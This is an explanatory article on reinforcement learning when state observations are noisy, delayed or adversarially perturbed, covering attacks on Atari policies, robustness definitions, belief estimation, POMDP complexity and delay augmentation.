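# Reinforcement learning when the state information is noisy, delayed or attacked

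## Acting on a state report that may be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The program learns a policy, a rule that maps the state of its environment to an action. Most of the theory assumes that the policy receives the state itself. In a working system, it receives a report of the state from a camera, a GPS receiver or the sensors in a robot's joints, and that report can be noisy, late or altered by an attacker. The policy chooses its action based on the report, but the action's effect depends on the true state. For example, a car with a GPS error of a few metres may steer as if it were on a different road.

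A policy is loosely called robust if it still does well under such errors. Engineers pursue robustness in six main ways. They estimate the true state from past reports, build the delay into the state, plan for the worst environment within some range, train policies whose actions barely change under small errors, train policies against attackers, or prove a lower bound on performance. Engineers who use different approaches disagree partly because they mean different things by "error" and "robust", so both words need precise definitions.

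### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which dates from 1950s operations research. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At step $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$ and the policy $\pi$ chooses action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a next state drawn from $P$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so remembering earlier states does not improve a policy that receives the true state.

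Training aims at a high discounted return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as a reward now. Two further quantities turn up in nearly every method, and Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, give the usual definitions. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ when $\pi$ chooses every action. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses all the later ones:

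$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\right]$$

The experiments often use two learning algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate Q-values and takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the action probabilities directly. It raises the probabilities of actions that did better than average and clips each update to keep the new policy close to the old one.

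The following sorting example illustrates these ideas. A robot has two buttons, $l$ and $r$, and a part lies either on the left, $L$, or on the right, $R$. Pressing the button that matches the part's side gives a reward of 1, and pressing the other gives 0. Between steps, the part switches sides with probability 0.1, whichever button the robot presses. The part is equally likely to start on either side, so by symmetry both sides are equally likely at every step. The robot sees a report of the part's side at each step but does not see its rewards while it works.

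If the reports are correct, a robot that presses the reported side earns a reward of 1 a step. With $\gamma=0.9$, its return is $1/(1-0.9)=10$ from either state, so $V(L)=V(R)=10$. One wrong press loses one reward, so $Q(L,r)=0+0.9\times 10=9$, compared with $Q(L,l)=10$. If every report names the wrong side, the same robot earns 0. It cannot notice the error, because its rewards are hidden and flipped reports have the same statistics as correct ones. A robot that ignores the reports and tosses a coin earns 0.5 a step on average in both cases.

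### Noise, delay and deliberate corruption

The symbol $x_t$ denotes the report at step $t$, which papers usually call the "observation". Under random noise, $x_t$ comes from a fixed distribution $O(\cdot\mid s_t)$ that depends on the true state $s_t$. Under a delay of $d$ steps, $x_t=s_{t-d}$. Under deliberate corruption, $x_t=\nu(s_t)$, where an attacker chooses $\nu$ to lower the return.

An engineer can measure how often noise causes each error and average over those frequencies, which do not change with the policy. If the sorting robot's reports are wrong with probability $p$, independently at each step, then following them earns an average reward of $1-p$ per step. A delayed report accurately describes an earlier state, so the robot is uncertain only about what has happened since. That depends partly on its own actions, which it can record.

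An attacker's choice depends on the policy, so the most damaging report for one policy may be harmless to another. For this reason, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that the older model of decisions under noisy observation cannot represent the worst case, because its observation probabilities are fixed. They replace it with the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an attacker alters the reports but not the true state.

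Modelling an attacker can be useful even when no real one exists. Zhang and colleagues also treat the attacker as a stand-in for the worst measurement error a sensor could make, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, note that many methods designed for natural faults train against an attacker for the same reason. However, an attacker may not be a good model of a natural fault. For example, if a badly calibrated sensor always reads two centimetres high, the error doesn't fit the description of an attack well, because nobody intends it, or that of random noise, because it never averages out.

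### Errors in the dynamics, the actions and the rewards

A policy can also fail when every report is correct. The floor may be more slippery than it was in the training simulator, which is an error in the dynamics (the transition probabilities $P$). The motors may also not carry out the command. Xu and colleagues list actuator noise, limited power and actuator failure as causes of such action errors. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* describes two models of these errors, both from Tessler and colleagues. In the first, the chosen action has a fixed probability of being replaced by a corrupted one. In the second, the robot executes a blend of the chosen action and a corrupted one.

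Schott and colleagues distinguish report errors from dynamics errors by how they affect what happens next. A wrong report at one step affects the future only if it changes the action at that step, whereas altered dynamics change the next state directly, whatever the policy does. A policy can therefore always make itself immune to wrong reports by ignoring all reports, as the coin-tossing robot does, though it then loses any useful information they contain. Ignoring reports does not make it immune to altered dynamics, such as a slippery floor.

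Reward errors matter mostly during training. A deployed policy with fixed weights does not use rewards, so Schott and colleagues leave them out of their account of robustness during deployment. An attacker who can falsify rewards during training can make the policy learn bad behavior, and Xu and colleagues cover that case. Attackers can also corrupt state reports during training, but the usual setting is an attack on a deployed policy.

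The importance of errors in the state report, relative to other errors, depends on the machine. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a software library and benchmark, sorts errors by where they enter: reports, actions, dynamics, rewards, timing, and the look or meaning of the scene. In a simulated hopping robot, delay alone cut the score by about two-thirds, because acting late while balancing makes the robot fall. Altered dynamics did even more damage, both there and in a pushing task. By contrast, a robot-arm policy that works from camera images kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the largest image blur.

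### Why one wrong action costs more than one wrong label

Unlike an image classifier's error on one picture, a policy's error affects what happens next, because the policy's action helps determine the next state, which in turn determines the available actions and their rewards.

An identity from Kakade and Langford (2002) expresses this exactly, and Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, apply it to wrong reports. Let $\pi_\nu$ be the policy $\pi$ as it behaves when the attacker $\nu$ supplies its reports, and let the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ be the gain or loss from taking $a$ once instead of leaving the choice to $\pi$. Then

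$$J(\pi_\nu)=J(\pi)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the states and actions that occur while the attacker supplies the reports. The future enters twice. Each advantage already includes the later cost of a single slip. And the average runs over the states that the misled policy reaches, some of which the policy may never have met in training. A walking robot with correct reports seldom finds itself halfway to the ground.

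In the sorting example, each wrong press has an advantage of $9-10=-1$ and the weights $\gamma^t$ add up to 10, so the formula gives a loss of 10, the whole return. Errors compound in most real tasks, but here they only add up, because the presses do not move the part.

The standard defence for classifiers is adversarial training, which mixes altered examples into the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that applying it directly to reinforcement learning often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. They cite an earlier attempt on the video game Pong that raised the score under attack from −21 to −5, where possible scores run from −21 to +21.

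### The first attacks on Atari policies

By 2017 it was well known that a change too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested whether such changes could also disrupt trained policies that play video games from screen images. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three learning algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). TRPO and A3C learn action probabilities directly, as PPO does. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept at most three of the best. Each policy received the last four frames in greyscale, at 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Scores were averaged over ten plays.

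Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one calculation per input. Let $\ell(x)$ be a loss that is small when the policy gives a high probability to the action it currently favours. The attacker computes how $\ell$ changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(x)\right)$$

A linear function $w^\top x$ shows most simply why such small steps suffice. The attack changes its value by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, where the terms for the roughly 28,000 inputs add up because they all have the same sign. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. The experiment is therefore evidence about attackers but not about ordinary sensor noise.

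With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the score fell by half or more in many cases. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so changes this small disappear when the frames are saved as ordinary images. This limits the threat, because a camera with 8-bit output could not pass on the changes, and an attacker would have to alter the pixel values inside the computer. The attack lowered the scores of DQN policies most, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Another version of the attack changes a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, it added a false ball below the real one, and the policy lost the point.

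Huang and colleagues then tested attackers without access to the policy's internals. A "white-box" attacker, which has that access, can compute the gradient directly. A "black-box" attacker, which lacks it, can train its own policy on the same game, compute altered frames for that policy, and feed them to the target. This worked less well than the white-box attack, and worse still when the attacker did not know which algorithm had produced the target. In most games it still cut the score considerably, especially at larger budgets, so keeping the weights secret is a weak defence.

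These drops probably understate the danger. The attack makes the agent less likely to choose its favoured action in each frame, without planning for the whole game. An attacker who minimises the return over many steps can do at least as much damage.

### The perturbation set and the budget

If an attacker could send any report at all, the reports would be worthless and little would remain to study. Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict the attacker to a perturbation set $B(s)$, the set of reports that may appear when the true state is $s$. They have in mind neighbours of $s$, such as the readings within a sensor's known margin of error. The most common choice lets every coordinate of the report move by at most a budget $\varepsilon$:

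$$B(s)=\{\hat s : \|\hat s-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any coordinate. Other norms limit the total change and let the attacker concentrate it in a few coordinates, as with the false ball in Pong. The sorting example has only two possible reports, so either $B(L)=\{L\}$ and the report is always correct, or $B(L)=\{L,R\}$ and the attacker can send either one.

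The uniform budget describes most machines poorly, though it is convenient. Chen, Liu and Katz took a PPO policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and added a constant error to one coordinate of the state report at a time. Without errors, the policy scored an average of 3,548 over 20 episodes. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle left the score almost unchanged at 3,584. The same error reduced the score to 1,094 when added to the torso's height and to 415 when added to its angular velocity. A budget of 0.4 for every coordinate therefore allows the same size of error where it has almost no effect as where it ruins the gait. The same problem occurs with camera images. In the robot-arm test of Chen, Hu and colleagues, a change in brightness altered the frames about seven times as much as the blur did, but barely affected performance.

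Chen, Liu and Katz propose choosing how much return one is willing to lose, then computing the largest errors in each coordinate at each state that keep the loss within that tolerance. Their method relies on approximations, so it controls the loss only roughly. It also gives each policy its own perturbation set, which makes it better suited to diagnosing one policy than to comparing several. Most papers keep the uniform budget for comparisons, and a robustness figure then means little unless $B(s)$ is reported with it.

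### What "robust" can mean

Even with $B(s)$ fixed, authors who call a policy robust may have any of five properties in mind. The sorting example pulls them apart. These are the average rewards per step of three simple robots under three kinds of report:

| Robot | Correct reports | Always flipped | Always "L" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the reported side | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Presses the other side | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
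| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The least demanding goal is a high average return under known noise. If reports are randomly wrong one time in five, a robot that follows them averages a reward of 0.8 per step, well above what it would get by choosing actions with a coin flip.

A stricter meaning is a high worst-case return, $\min_\nu J(\pi_\nu)$ over all attackers that stay within $B(s)$. When the attacker may send anything, the follower's worst-case return is 0 and the coin's is 0.5. No robot can guarantee more than 0.5, because the attacker can always report "L", which gives the robot no information. More generally, Schott and colleagues describe how the best worst-case policy moves towards choosing all actions with equal probability as the range of permitted disturbances grows very large. This is a good reason to keep $B(s)$ realistic.

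Some researchers instead study the gap between a policy's nominal return, which it earns with correct reports, and its worst-case return. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) shows that several popular training methods in effect reduce an upper bound on this gap. However, a policy can have a small gap and still perform poorly. The coin has a gap of zero but earns half the follower's nominal return. The paper's constrained formulation avoids this problem by maximising the nominal return subject to a floor $d$ on the worst-case return. Whoever chooses $d$ must decide explicitly how much nominal return to give up for a given level of protection.

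Regret, the fourth meaning, is how far a policy falls short of some better course of action in the same circumstances. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains policies to keep approximate regret low and reports better results against strong attacks, including ones absent from training. A policy's regret depends on how well the alternatives do. When every report reads "L", the coin has no regret because nothing does better. When every report is flipped, the coin falls 0.5 a step short of the robot that presses the side opposite the report. A worst-case score rates the coin the same in both situations. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) uses a related measure based on beliefs, which are probabilities for the true state given the reports so far.

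The last meaning is a certificate, which is a proved lower bound on the return under any attacker within the budget. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) is a recent example. Experiments cannot supply this bound because they try only particular attacks, and a stronger one may exist. The proof for the coin-tossing robot takes one line, since its press does not depend on the report and so no report can push its average below 0.5. A neural network that uses its reports needs a much longer argument because nobody can try every report in $B(s)$ one at a time.

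## Estimating the true state from noisy reports

Engineers who favour estimation have the robot treat each report as evidence, combine it with its other information, and act on the resulting estimate. In the sorting example, by contrast, one robot treats every report as the truth, and the other tosses a coin and ignores reports that are usually right. Suppose a car's GPS places it thirty metres to the left of where it was a tenth of a second ago. The car cannot have moved that far, so it should give the reading little weight and keep steering as before. It can do this without driving more cautiously or using a second sensor.

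If the engineer knows how the sensor errs and how the environment changes, this approach also provably earns at least as high an expected return as any other use of the reports.

### The belief and its update

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a Markov decision process with two additions: a set of possible reports, and the probability $O(x\mid s)$ of receiving report $x$ when the true state is $s$. The policy never receives $s$ itself. It may use every report and action so far, but that list grows at each step. The belief condenses the list into one probability per state:

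$$b_t(s)=\Pr(s_t=s\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

The robot can update its belief without going back over the list. It first allows for what may have happened since the last report. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so

$$\bar b_{t+1}(s')=\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)$$

Then the new report arrives. Its probability depends only on the new true state, so by Bayes' rule the robot multiplies each state's probability by the chance that this state would produce this report, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

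$$b_{t+1}(s')=\frac{O(x_{t+1}\mid s')\,\bar b_{t+1}(s')}{\sum_{s''}O(x_{t+1}\mid s'')\,\bar b_{t+1}(s'')}$$

*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) combines both steps in one formula, which also covers sensors whose errors depend on the last action.

Suppose the sorting robot's sensor names the wrong side 20% of the time. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in $L$, and a first reading of $L$ raises it to 0.80. A step later the part may have switched sides, so the belief falls to $0.9\times0.80+0.1\times0.20=0.74$. A second $L$ then raises it to

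$$\frac{0.8\times0.74}{0.8\times0.74+0.2\times0.26}=0.92$$

while an $R$ lowers it to $0.148/0.356=0.42$.

After an $L$ and then an $R$, the robot should therefore press $r$, as it would without memory, though the earlier reading makes it less sure. Memory first changes the action after two readings of $L$ followed by an $R$. The belief in $L$ is then still 0.56, so the robot presses $l$ despite the latest reading. Over all possible sequences of reports, the estimating robot presses the correct button 80% of the time in its first two steps and about 83% of the time from the fifth step on. The follower stays at 80%. The gain is small because the part moves so often that old readings soon become uninformative. It would be much larger for a part that switched once in a hundred steps.

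### Optimal on paper, hard to compute

An agent can safely keep the belief and discard the history it summarizes. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives two conditions under which a summary of the past loses nothing that matters. The summary must predict both the next reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. The belief meets both conditions, so an engineer can treat the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs. The best policy for that process has the highest expected return of any policy, including those that use the whole history.

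That policy is easy to find in the sorting example. The presses don't change the state or reveal anything about it, so the robot should press the more likely side. In most problems, actions change the state and also reveal information about it. A robot that is unsure where a part lies might use a step to move its camera, and a planner has to weigh that step against the later rewards it makes possible. The planner has to do this for every belief the robot might reach, and even with only two states, the possible beliefs form a continuum.

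In general this is intractable. Planning takes only polynomial time when the policy receives the true state, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that it is PSPACE-complete when the policy receives only partial information about the state. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though possibly only in exponential time, and its complete problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, cite proofs that coming within a fixed distance of the best return is also PSPACE-hard. With discounted rewards over an unlimited time, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given return. For the long-run average reward, as Asadi and colleagues note, no algorithm can even approximate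 the best value in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* concludes that a designer must choose between fast planning and a guarantee of near-optimal performance, unless some widely held conjectures of complexity theory are false. The best memoryless policy is NP-hard to find and may be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory.

These are worst cases, and some of them are rather artificial. Golowich and colleagues looked closely at one of the classic hardness constructions and found that its reports carry no information about the state at all. They ask instead what happens when the sensor is at least somewhat informative. Their condition, $\gamma$-observability, requires that any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ about the state lead to distributions of reports that differ by at least $\gamma$ times as much as the beliefs do:

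$$\|O^\top b-O^\top b'\|_1\ge\gamma\,\|b-b'\|_1$$

The sorting robot's sensor satisfies this condition with $\gamma=0.6$. For any fixed $\gamma$, the paper gives a planning algorithm that runs in quasipolynomial time, growing roughly like $n^{\log n}$, which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. The algorithm works because the effect of a wrong starting belief soon fades. The bound on the expected error is multiplied by $1-\gamma^4$ at each step, or about 0.87 for the sorting robot, so a short window of recent reports is nearly as good as the whole history.

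Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, get a similar running time from a weaker condition. They require only that some rule for guessing the state from a single report is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is. For the sorting sensor, $\rho=0.8$. Over enough steps, at least one guess is almost certainly right. Since there is no way to tell which one, the planner tracks a probability distribution over how long ago the last correct guess occurred. The best $\rho$ for a given sensor can be computed quickly, whereas computing the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard in the worst case. Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time, and Golowich and colleagues show that, under a standard conjecture, no algorithm can, even for informative sensors.

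### Doyle's counterexample

All of these guarantees assume that the model is exactly right. John Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) is the classic warning about that assumption. In a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the state changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian, and the cost is quadratic. It is one of the few partially observable problems with a simple exact solution. An estimator called the Kalman filter computes the mean of the belief, and the controller multiplies that mean by fixed gains. Engineers can design the filter and the controller separately, and the combination is optimal.

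A controller of this kind that receives the true state also has generous stability margins. It keeps the system stable even if the motor responds half as strongly as the model assumes, or many times more strongly. Doyle showed that no such margins are guaranteed when the controller uses an optimal estimator's output instead of the true state.

His example has two state variables, one motor and one sensor. Let $f$ be the controller's gain and $d$ the estimator's gain, and suppose the real motor multiplies every command by $m$, where the model assumes $m=1$. The system can be stable only if

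$$1+(1-m)\,df>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m<1+\frac{1}{df}$$

Both gains grow without limit as the designer penalises deviations more heavily and assumes more random disturbance. With $d=f=100$, a motor more than 0.01% stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable. When the same controller receives the true state, the system is stable for every $m$ above 0.02. The instability arises because the estimator uses its model of the motor to predict the effect of each command. An error in the model therefore causes an error in the estimate, and the controller reacts strongly to it.

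Doyle proved that optimal designs can be fragile to small modelling errors, though many are not. In his example, the error is in the model of the dynamics, and the sensor model is correct. Since optimality alone does not guarantee robustness to small modelling errors, an engineer has to check for it separately.

### Learning the estimator from data

Sinha and Mahajan name two practical obstacles to acting on an exact belief. Updating the belief takes a lot of computation for the small processors in many robots, and it requires a model that a learning robot usually lacks. The policy can instead keep some other summary $z_t$ of the past and update it by a rule $z_{t+1}=\phi(z_t,x_{t+1},a_t)$. The simplest summary is the last few reports, such as the four frames that the Atari policies of Huang and colleagues received. A recurrent neural network instead learns the rule $\phi$.

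Engineers often combine this with injected noise, adding random errors to the simulator's reports so that the network learns which actions still earn rewards despite them. A memoryless sorting robot trained with 20% errors can learn nothing better than to follow its sensor, but a recurrent one can learn to overrule a single $R$ after two $L$s without being given the error rate. The learned rule fits the training noise, though, and may work badly if the real sensor errs differently.

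World models are a more elaborate version: neural networks that learn to predict what will happen next, with the policy taking their recurrent memory as input. *CyberWorld* (2026) uses one to defend computer networks. It treats the memory as a learned summary for predicting the future and does not require it to match the exact belief, so the theorem about optimal returns no longer applies.

Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and correct its input. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) does this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Such a network learns to predict the noise added to clean data, then removes it over several small steps. DMBP starts from the reported state, rather than from pure noise as an image generator does. It also receives the last action and its own earlier estimates, so it can compare the reported state with where the robot should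 be. It runs the restoration 50 times in parallel and passes the average to the policy.

When the network estimates the state from its own earlier estimates, one bad estimate spoils the next. Yang and Xu therefore train it over several consecutive steps, feeding its estimates back in as inputs, so that it learns to cope with its own errors. On Hopper, errors accumulated severely with the usual one-step training, and training over six steps was enough to prevent this.

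They tested DMBP on simulated robots from D4RL, a benchmark for offline learning (learning from recorded data with no further trials). A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. These are scores for one policy, Diffusion QL, with Gaussian noise added to every coordinate of the report:

| Robot and training data | No noise | Noise (standard deviation) | Policy alone | With DMBP |
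|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed quality | 95.7 | 0.10 | 25.9 | 85.9 |
| Hopper, mixed quality | 95.7 | 0.15 | 17.9 | 72.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed quality | 93.1 | 0.15 | 19.2 | 91.3 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 0.05 | 4.8 | 75.2 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 0.10 | 3.3 | 39.8 |

DMBP raises scores substantially, but policies trained on expert data often stay well below their noise-free scores. On HalfCheetah with noise of 0.10, the policy trained on mixed data scored 45.6 with DMBP, close to its noise-free score of 47.7. The policy trained on expert data scored only 39.8, compared with 92.9 without noise. DMBP can also fill in missing state coordinates. When one to five coordinates were hidden, the scores of policies trained on mixed-quality data fell only slightly.

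The results against attacks are more mixed. For each step, Yang and Xu drew 20 candidate reports within the budget, restored each with DMBP, and kept the most damaging. Against one such attack on Hopper, DMBP raised the score from 9.9 to 38.3. Against another, on a policy trained with expert data, the score was 59.2 with DMBP and 66.7 without it. A determined attacker would also search more thoroughly than 20 random candidates.

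Later work deals with some of DMBP's limits. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), DMBP does poorly without the true initial state, and engineers must set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each type and scale of noise. That paper puts a forecasting module in front of DMBP to subtract constant offsets, such as a two-centimetre error from a badly calibrated sensor. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), who include both creators of DMBP, point out in *ADG* that DMBP also needs clean training data, and they use diffusion to repair that data. In *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2025) treat the incoming report as already partly noisy, so their model removes more noise in use than it adds in training. The model then keeps only the state features that matter for future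 rewards and transitions. On six simulated robot tasks, its returns were at least 14.18% higher than those of every method they compared it with.

### When the reports follow no sensor model

Zhang and colleagues raise the main objection to estimation, which is that an attacker follows no fixed $O(x\mid s)$. A robot that applies Bayes' rule with the wrong $O$ can do worse than one that doesn't estimate the state at all. Suppose an attacker makes the sorting robot's reports wrong at random 80% of the time. The robot cannot detect this, for the same reason that it cannot detect fully flipped reports. The follower presses the correct button 20% of the time, but the estimating robot does so only about 17% of the time, because combining several misleading reports makes it more confident in the wrong state.

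One answer is to drop the probabilities and keep only what the budget guarantees. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, have the policy track a set $M_t$ of all the true states that are consistent with the reports so far. After each action, the robot replaces $M_t$ with the set $M'_t$ of states that it could have reached from there. When the next report arrives, it discards every state that could not have produced it:

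$$M_{t+1}=M'_t\cap\{s:x_{t+1}\in B(s)\}$$

For example, suppose a part slides along a rail by at most 1 cm per step, and each report of its position is wrong by at most 3 cm. If the first report is 10 cm, the part is between 7 and 13 cm. One step later, it is between 6 and 14 cm. If the next report is 14 cm, the part must also be between 11 and 17 cm, which narrows the set of possible positions to 11 to 14 cm. An attacker can choose false reports that keep this set wide, but the set will still contain the true position as long as each report is within 3 cm of it.

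The robot then takes the action with the best worst case:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\min_{s\in M_t}Q(s,a)$$

This protection can make the robot too pessimistic. The set doesn't show how likely each member is, so the robot plans for the worst one even when it is very improbable. In the sorting example with $B(L)=B(R)=\{L,R\}$, the set always contains both sides, so the robot plans for a miss at every step, although pressing the same button every time would earn 0.5 on average. Sun and Zheng bound the loss from this pessimism for a simplified version without memory. Their bound shrinks in proportion to the budget, but it is too loose to predict performance in a large problem because it grows with the number of states and contains the factor $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 190 for a discount factor of 0.9.

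Computing the exact set is also infeasible when the state has many coordinates, so Sun and Zheng approximate it in two ways. For small states, a recurrent network trained on random actions and random attacks outputs a few likely true states. For video games, a diffusion model turns the altered frame into several clean ones. The policy then plans for the worst of these candidates. Neither version guarantees that the true state is in the set, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

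In a simulated grid where the robot must find gold and avoid a bomb, the recurrent version averaged 176 points over ten episodes against a gradient-based attack with a budget of 0.5. An ordinary DQN scored −53, and SA-DQN, a policy that Zhang and colleagues trained to be insensitive to small changes, scored −100. Against an attack that lowers the probability of the best action, the recurrent version's advantage nearly vanished. It scored 114 and the ordinary DQN scored 98, with standard deviations above 100 for both. In Pong, the diffusion version scored 19.3 out of 21 against a learned attacker that could change each pixel by 15/255, while SA-DQN scored −20. The diffusion version had trained with a budget of only 1/255, and its protection lowered its score by about one point when there was no attack.

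Sun and Zheng attribute these results to combining estimation with worst-case planning, and their grid tests support this. Worst-case planning alone scored −71, estimation alone 46, and both together 176. In Pong, however, diffusion alone scored 18.8, and worst-case planning added only half a point, which is within the noise. Nearly all the improvement there came from restoring the frames. Restoration works because pixel-by-pixel changes produce frames that the game could never display, and a network trained on real frames can remove those changes. If an attacker instead turned one valid frame into another, for example by moving the ball, the network would have nothing unrealistic to remove.

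Attackers can also target the estimator, which, unlike a memoryless policy, carries errors forward from one step to the next. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on world models, includes attacks on the recurrent memory, the value estimates and the imagined futures as well as the current action, since all of them depend on the same encoding of the image. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated robot arm that shifts the encoding towards that of a different state, so the planner starts from the wrong state. Sun and Zheng left open how to design a strong attack on their own belief estimate. How well any policy with memory can do against an attacker who knows how that memory works is a question for game theory.

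## Acting on delayed reports

Delay is easier to deal with than noise or an attack because a delayed report correctly describes an earlier state. If the robot records its own actions and knows how the environment responds to them, it can work out the probability of each possible current state without a model of sensor errors. A planner can therefore rewrite the delayed problem as an ordinary Markov decision process, and the best policy for that process is also the best possible policy under the same delay. However, the rewritten problem grows exponentially with the delay, and much recent research tries to avoid that growth.

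### The augmented state

A delayed state isn't enough to predict what happens next. If a car was in the middle of its lane half a second ago, its position now depends on how it has steered since. The augmented state supplies the missing information by joining the last state received to the actions taken since:

$$\tilde s_t=(s_{t-d},\,a_{t-d},\,a_{t-d+1},\dots,a_{t-1})$$

This restores the Markov property. The next state to arrive is $s_{t-d+1}$, and its probabilities $P(\cdot\mid s_{t-d},a_{t-d})$ depend only on the first two entries of $\tilde s_t$. The robot then drops $a_{t-d}$ from the list and adds $a_t$ at the end, which involves no chance at all. Nothing earlier in the history matters. Since the robot doesn't know the present state, the reward for an action becomes an average over the states it might be in:

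$$\tilde R(\tilde s_t,a)=\sum_s b(s\mid\tilde s_t)\,R(s,a)$$

The belief $b$ comes from running the prediction half of the belief update $d$ times, once for each recorded action.

In the sorting example, each step multiplies the gap between the chance that the part is still on the reported side and the chance that it is on the other by $0.9-0.1=0.8$. A reading $d$ steps old is therefore right with probability

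$$\frac{1+0.8^d}{2}$$

which is 0.90 at one step and 0.76 at three. The best policy is to press the reported side, and earlier readings cannot improve on it. So the exact solution doesn't win back what the delay costs. In general, as Liotet proves in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the best attainable return can only get worse as the delay grows. It may do so abruptly. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, describe a case in which a short delay costs nothing and a slightly longer one costs a great deal.

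The number of augmented states is $|S|\times|A|^d$. The sorting robot has only 16 at a delay of three steps. A robot with 100 possible positions and four moves has about 100,000 augmented states at a delay of five steps and about 100 million at ten.

A learner that treated the augmented states as unrelated would need an amount of experience that grows exponentially with the delay. Chen, Meng and colleagues show that far less is enough, because the only unknowns are the one-step transitions of the original problem and the distribution of the delay. They bound the total regret over $K$ training episodes, measured against the best policy with the same delay. The bound grows with $\sqrt{|S||A|K}$ and with a polynomial in the episode length and the longest delay. It applies to problems small enough to store as tables, and it limits only the experience needed, not the computation, since the planner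 still has to choose an action for every augmented state.

### Late reports and late actions

Actions can also be delayed, as when a command takes several steps to reach the motors. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, reduced both kinds of delay to undelayed problems that differ from the original only in the size of the state space. For delayed actions, the augmented state consists of the current state and the commands that have not yet taken effect. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proves a version of this result and uses it to train simulated robots.

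Late reports and late actions are equivalent problems because the robot has the same information in both. If reports are $k$ steps late, the robot chooses the action for time $t$ at time $t$, when it knows the states up to $t-k$ and its own actions up to $t-1$. If actions are $k$ steps late, it has to choose that action at time $t-k$, when it knows the states up to $t-k$ and has already chosen the actions that take effect up to $t-1$. A sorting robot that sees the part immediately but takes three steps to press a button is therefore right 76% of the time, just like one that reads the part's side three steps late.

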